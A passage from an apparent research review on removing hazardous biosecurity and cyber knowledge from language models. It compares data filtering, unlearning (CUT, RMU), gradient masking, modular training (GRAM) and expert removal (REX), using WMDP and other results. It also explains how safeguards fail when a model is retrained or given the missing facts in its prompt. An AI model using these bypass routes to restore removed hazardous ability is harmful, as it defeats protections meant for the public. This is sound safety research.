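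Exclusivity is also the hardest of the three to measure. Researchers can only measure it against the abilities they think to test, and WAGLE and MemFlex, which use gradients to find it, did no better than random selection on TOFU. Exclusivity also doesn't guarantee that a removed ability stays removed. That depends on whether the change erases the ability or only cancels it, and on how easily the remaining weights can relearn it.

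It is still unclear whether skills are harder to remove than facts, because no study has compared the two under matched conditions. The experiments on facts used different models, removal methods and control tasks from the experiments on skills. A fair comparison would apply the same method to both in one model, with the same limit on how many weights can change, the same tests of other abilities and the same retraining afterwards.

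A fair comparison between removing skills and removing facts would need targets of similar size. One fact is a much smaller target than all of arithmetic, so the natural counterpart to a skill is a large set of facts that the model recalls about as accurately and that appeared about as often in training. If removing the skill still did more damage to other abilities, researchers could check whether the skill shares more of its components with those abilities or whether something else about skills was responsible.

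## What this means for removing hazardous domain competence

A developer can make a model useless for a dangerous task by removing just one thing the task requires. Hazardous domain competence has three components that a developer could target. Domain facts are fact associations specific to the field. Domain procedures are procedural skills specific to the field, such as working out why an experiment failed. General reasoning includes planning, arithmetic and reading, which the model also uses for everything else. In engine repair, for example, how tightly to fasten a particular bolt is a fact, tracing a fault from its symptoms is a procedure, and keeping a long job in order takes general reasoning.

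The three positions lead to different expectations about removing each part.

| Part removed | Shared primitives | Many inputs | Narrow or shared machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain facts | Little harm to other abilities | Hard to locate one by one | Rare facts come out cleanly, but other rare facts may go with them |
| Domain procedures | Harm to legitimate work that uses the same operations | Easy to locate from many worked examples | Depends on how specialized the procedure's machinery is |
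| General reasoning | Harm to almost everything | Easy to locate, with no prediction about harm | Harm to almost everything |

Removing general reasoning would ruin the model, so a developer has to choose between removing facts and removing procedures. The composition argument favours removing facts. The argument from many inputs favours removing procedures, at least in that they would be easier to find. If the third position is right, the developer would first have to measure how widely the model uses the mechanisms behind each. A developer who removes only facts should expect that the model can still use those facts when a prompt supplies them, since the curvature edit barely affected questions that came with a source in the prompt.

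### What the WMDP test measures

Much of the evidence about hazardous competence comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, is close to, or is a component of hazardous knowledge. They left anything they considered sensitive out of the public set, including 122 biosecurity questions that they kept private. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public test seems to be a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous facts.

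A multiple-choice score is a better measure of whether a model knows hazardous facts than of whether it can use them. According to Li, Pan and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. The cybersecurity questions come closest to testing a skill because some require the model to interpret code, though it still only has to pick one of four answers.

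Because there are four options, a model that guesses scores 25 percent. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, then

$$\text{score} = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad k = \frac{\text{score} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

After correcting for guessing on four-option questions, a score of 62.5 percent would mean that the model knows half the answers. Even this correction can give too high an estimate. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions. They made one stricter version by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. A second version compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer, without showing it the options.

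Li, Pan and colleagues also used WMDP to test an unlearning method, CUT, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward the activations produced by a prompt that calls the model a novice. In Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on biology and from 42.9 to 24.9 percent on cybersecurity, while the MMLU average fell by only 1.5 points. But the model did much worse on MMLU's virology and computer security sections, the legitimate subjects closest to the target. The removed knowledge could return when the researchers trained the model further.

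*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this kind of spillover to vocabulary and reasoning pathways that hazardous and harmless tasks share, which is the composition argument applied to a whole domain. A simpler explanation is that the retain set for CUT was general Wikipedia text, which gave the method little information about which parts of biology and computing to keep.

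### Heads that answer the test

Bair and colleagues searched for attention heads that WMDP performance depends on, using the same method that had found five heads behind much of Llama 3.1 8B's mathematical ability. None of their search methods found heads whose removal caused a large drop in WMDP scores, and the heads they found for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity overlapped.

In the two smaller Llama models, with three billion and one billion parameters, by contrast, one or two heads accounted for most of the drop in all three subjects after the researchers excluded universal heads. Switching off one of them brought accuracy on WMDP and MMLU close to 25 percent, but the average over three other benchmarks hardly changed. MMLU includes subjects such as law and history, so this head can't be specific to hazardous knowledge. Bair and colleagues suggest that it helps the model answer multiple-choice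 knowledge questions.

A developer who looked only at WMDP and the other three benchmarks would have concluded that the hazardous knowledge was gone, but the model might still have given the same facts when asked an open question. The version of WMDP without visible answer options could help detect this mistake.

The 8B search found a few dominant heads for mathematics but not for WMDP. This is weak evidence that skills are easier to locate than facts, because the search tested only attention heads, and much of fact retrieval happens in the MLPs. WMDP is also a collection of separate facts with no operation in common, whereas almost every problem in GSM8K requires arithmetic.

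### How missing facts can disable a skill

Removing facts may be enough to make a domain procedure fail, even if a developer can't find the procedure itself. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step needs a different domain fact, and one failure ruins the task. If the model completes each step with probability 0.95, it completes the task with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. If removing facts lowers the probability for each step to 0.60, the model completes the task with probability $0.60^{10}$, or about 0.006.

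| Situation | Success at each step | Success at all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Some facts removed | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Some facts removed, but the prompt supplies those for five steps | 0.95 for five steps, 0.60 for five | 0.06 |
| Some facts removed, but the model can retry each step once | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Some facts removed, but the prompt supplies all ten | 0.95 | 0.60 |

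The model in the second row has lost its practical ability even though its procedures are unchanged. A recall test would show only a moderate loss, from 95 to 60 percent, so recall scores can understate how much practical ability a removal eliminates.

The other rows show that this protection is fragile. A second attempt at each step raises the chance of overall success to 17 percent, since the probability of failing a step twice is $0.4 \times 0.4$. This assumes that the model or its user notices the failure and that the second attempt is independent of the first, which is unlikely if the model doesn't know the fact. Supplying the facts in the prompt is more effective. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) lists this as a basic limit of unlearning, because users can always add information to a model's context.

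O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the missing information, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This is a good reply when the user wants one fact. It is weaker for the ten-step task, because a person could look up all ten facts and still not know how to use them. The model could still provide that procedure after the facts were removed.

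Damage to a procedure would compound in the same way. A model that retained every fact but produced the right next step only 60 percent of the time would also complete the task about once in 165 attempts. Listing the facts in the prompt would not help, although detailed instructions might.

### Leaving the facts out of the training data

The most direct way to keep certain facts out of a model is to leave them out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. To filter the data, they flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from biosecurity papers, then used a small classifier to select which of these to remove. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the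 total.

The filtered models scored at about chance on the version of WMDP without visible options, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. After 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats, the models were still much more resistant to relearning the knowledge than models with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on unrelated Wikipedia text.

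O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to obtain.

They also tested the filtered models with the missing facts supplied in the prompt. They had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract. As in the last row of the ten-step table, filtering had removed facts but not the ability to use them, although answering a question from an abstract is much easier than carrying out a task.

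Circuit breaking partly closed this gap. It trains a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones, and this stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts. But every combination of defences failed against an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text does not reliably prevent harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge and can develop from almost any text, whereas scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. This resembles the distinction between narrow and shared machinery, but it concerns where in the data an ability comes from. By the same reasoning, filtering should remove a domain procedure if only the domain's own documents teach it, and should fail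 if a model can also learn it from ordinary science. Their experiments did not test this.

### Giving the knowledge a place during training

Filtering works only as well as the labels. The model learns from any hazardous document the filter misses, and it loses something useful when the filter removes a harmless one. In 2024, Cloud and others proposed an alternative called gradient routing, in which the developer reserves part of the model before training, steers the hazardous knowledge into it, and deletes that part afterwards. The developer then doesn't have to search the finished model for where the knowledge is stored.

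*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced selective gradient masking, the version used to train the six models that differed in how separate their biology knowledge was. It treats three kinds of training text differently.

| Training text | Weights the model uses to process it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as knowledge to remove | All | Only the reserved weights |
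| Labelled as knowledge to keep | All except the reserved weights | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Once training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model can still function because it was already trained on the second kind of text without them. The original form of gradient routing blocked part of the error signal as it passed back through the network, which distorted the updates to other weights. Selective masking calculates every gradient normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

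The method works surprisingly well even when some labels are missing. Once labelled examples have made the reserved weights useful for a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the ability they wanted to remove. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network.

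Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But English and Spanish use mostly different words, so they should be easier to separate than hazardous and harmless biology.

A harder test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of performance on other topics, the masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. Masking needed about 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance.

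The researchers then retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology as well as a model with its biology knowledge intact. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on the unwanted text in a random direction, needed 50 steps. The weakly filtered model needed 325, and the strictly filtered and masked models both needed 350. Some of the masked model's resistance to relearning biology may reflect slightly weaker general ability. When the researchers stopped training a weakly filtered model early to match the masked model's general performance, the two recovered along the same path in the later stages of retraining.

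These results weaken the composition argument as a claim about what is possible, because a developer can reduce in advance how much components are shared. But the evidence consists entirely of prediction loss measured on small models. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for a meaningful WMDP score and expect that a user could still supply the missing facts in a prompt.

### Separate modules for separate domains

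Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several domains at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small extra MLP for each domain beside the main MLP in every layer. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, the other $E_i$ are the domain modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off. The main MLP is always on.

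When the model trains on virology text, for example, the virology module is on and learns from every batch, while the rest of the model learns from only some batches. In the main experiment, the rest of the model had a one-half chance of learning from each batch. On general text, the developer occasionally switches on a random module so that the main model works equally well with or without it. After training, the developer could give one user the model with its virology module and another user the model without it.

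Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four special domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored the model on each domain by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss, so a score of 0.6 means that it predicts the domain's text as well as the ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training.

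With complete labels, GRAM matched filtering on both what it kept and what it removed, and it needed one training run instead of five. When half the training data had no labels, the average score on removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. GRAM also recovered less than a model treated with an unlearning method when both were retrained on about half a million tokens, but that is far fewer than the 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack.

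A score of 0.60 is far from ignorance, partly because most of what helps a model predict virology text is ordinary English. Roland and colleagues suggest that this is why removal looked more effective in larger models. A larger model has already learned the general language, so more of its remaining improvement comes from domain-specific knowledge. Across sizes from 50 million to five billion parameters, both filtering and GRAM left a gap on the removed domains that grew with model size, and a small gap on everything else. The two largest sizes had only one training run each, and at five billion parameters GRAM's result on the domain it kept was out of line with the rest.

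### Moving knowledge in a model that already exists

Gradient masking and GRAM require a developer to train a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to isolate hazardous knowledge in models that had already finished pretraining. Their method, REX, adds new experts to a mixture-of-experts model, moves hazardous knowledge into them and then removes those experts.

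Expert expansion creates the new experts by copying existing ones. The researchers scored each existing expert by how often the router chose it for hazardous text minus how often the router chose it for general text. In each layer, they copied the eight experts with the highest scores and weakened the originals. Like the score in selective pruning, this one favours experts used mainly for hazardous text over experts used heavily for both kinds.

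Selective gradient masking then lets hazardous text update only the new experts and general text update only the old ones, although both can update the router. The router also can't send general text to the new experts during this stage, so the old experts have to process it without them.

Routing differentiation trains the router to use the new experts for hazardous text and not for general text. One penalty applies if the new experts receive too little weight on hazardous text or too much on general text. Another applies if a new expert comes close to being one of the eight the router selects for a general token.

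After removing the new experts, the researchers used a light version of RMU to suppress hazardous knowledge in the rest of the model. The results for Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, show how much each step contributed.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts removed, no RMU | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU alone, applied to the original | 41.6% | 81.8% |
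| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Same model with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |

The main result, shown in the last two rows, is that removing the new experts lowers WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points and MMLU by 2.9. Compared with the original model, the loss on MMLU is 5.2 points. The new experts clearly hold enough to restore the hazardous knowledge. But without RMU, removing them left the model at 62.9 percent, which means the old parts of the network still held much of that knowledge.

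Removing experts at random would not have had the same effect. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 64.3 percent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen old experts left it at about 79 percent.

REX's clearest advantage appeared after further training. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, without the life-science material. The WMDP-Bio score for RMU, the strongest of nine unlearning methods before this training, rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent. REX's score rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent. If the model guesses on the questions it can't answer, a score of 42.8 percent implies that it can answer about 24 percent of them, compared with 78 percent for the original model.

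The result depends heavily on whether the model is fine-tuned before or after the new experts are removed. To get 42.8 percent, the developer puts the experts back, fine-tunes the whole model and removes them again. The experts absorb much of whatever hazardous knowledge returns, so removing them removes that knowledge too. When Jin, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the model after removing the experts, it reached 63.0 percent. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the removed experts, so 63.0 percent is probably a better guide to what they could restore by fine-tuning. An attacker would also use biology text, which this test excluded.

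Overall MMLU scores changed little, but the loss was larger in neighbouring subjects. In Intern-S2, the model without the new experts scored 68.2 percent on the biology and health subjects in MMLU and 83.2 percent on the others. With RMU alone, the scores were 85.8 and 84.2 percent. Moving the hazardous knowledge seems to have also moved a good deal of legitimate biology.

Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 also hurt its math performance. Accuracy on GSM8K word problems fell from 71.4 to 53.6 percent, then rose to 69.9 percent after fine-tuning. The quick recovery suggests that the model had not completely lost its mathematical ability, but the drop shows that a set of experts chosen for one domain can matter for a skill in another.

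### Harmful ability from harmless knowledge

All these methods need someone to decide which texts count as hazardous. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that this may not be enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into something harmful. If a developer removes one way of doing a dangerous task, the model might reconstruct it or find another from the science it still knows. Removing that science too would take away useful knowledge the developer wants the model to keep. They therefore consider unlearning more promising for personal data, where the target is a specific, identifiable piece of information, than for controlling abilities.

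This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and its strength depends on which facts are missing. A model can sometimes derive a fact from general principles, but it can't derive an arbitrary one, such as a name or a measured value that it can't infer from anything else it knows. Reconstruction also has to succeed at every step. In the ten-step example, suppose the model can recover half of the success rate it lost at each step. Its success rate per step rises from 0.60 to 0.775, and its chance of completing the task rises from 0.006 to about 0.08. That is still far below the original completion rate of 0.60, but 13 times the rate without reconstruction. Models that reason better can reconstruct more, so the same removal would protect less in a more capable model.

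### Recall tests and practical tasks

None of these studies tested whether removal stops a model from carrying out a hazardous procedure or a harmless stand-in for one. Li, Pan and colleagues tested the hazardous domain with multiple-choice questions, as did Jin, Ma and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues also used questions with the answer options hidden and questions with a source in the prompt, and they note that real risk may require other abilities, such as using tools. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues both measured prediction loss. Several studies tested practical skills, such as solving word problems, but only to check that the model had kept them.

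The evidence therefore supports removing domain facts, but there is almost no evidence on removing domain procedures. Lisp, one of the domains in the GRAM experiment, comes closest to a procedural skill. But a model's loss on Lisp code can rise because the model can no longer recall function names, even if it could still write a correct program given a manual.

A researcher could safely test whether removal affects facts or procedures by switching off the Lisp module in a model large enough to program well, then asking the model to write working programs with and without a reference manual in the prompt. If the manual restored its performance, the removal would have mainly affected facts. If the model still failed with the manual but could program in Python, the removal would have affected a procedure specific to Lisp. The same design would work for a harmless laboratory skill, as long as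 the researcher scored completed tasks instead of answers to questions.
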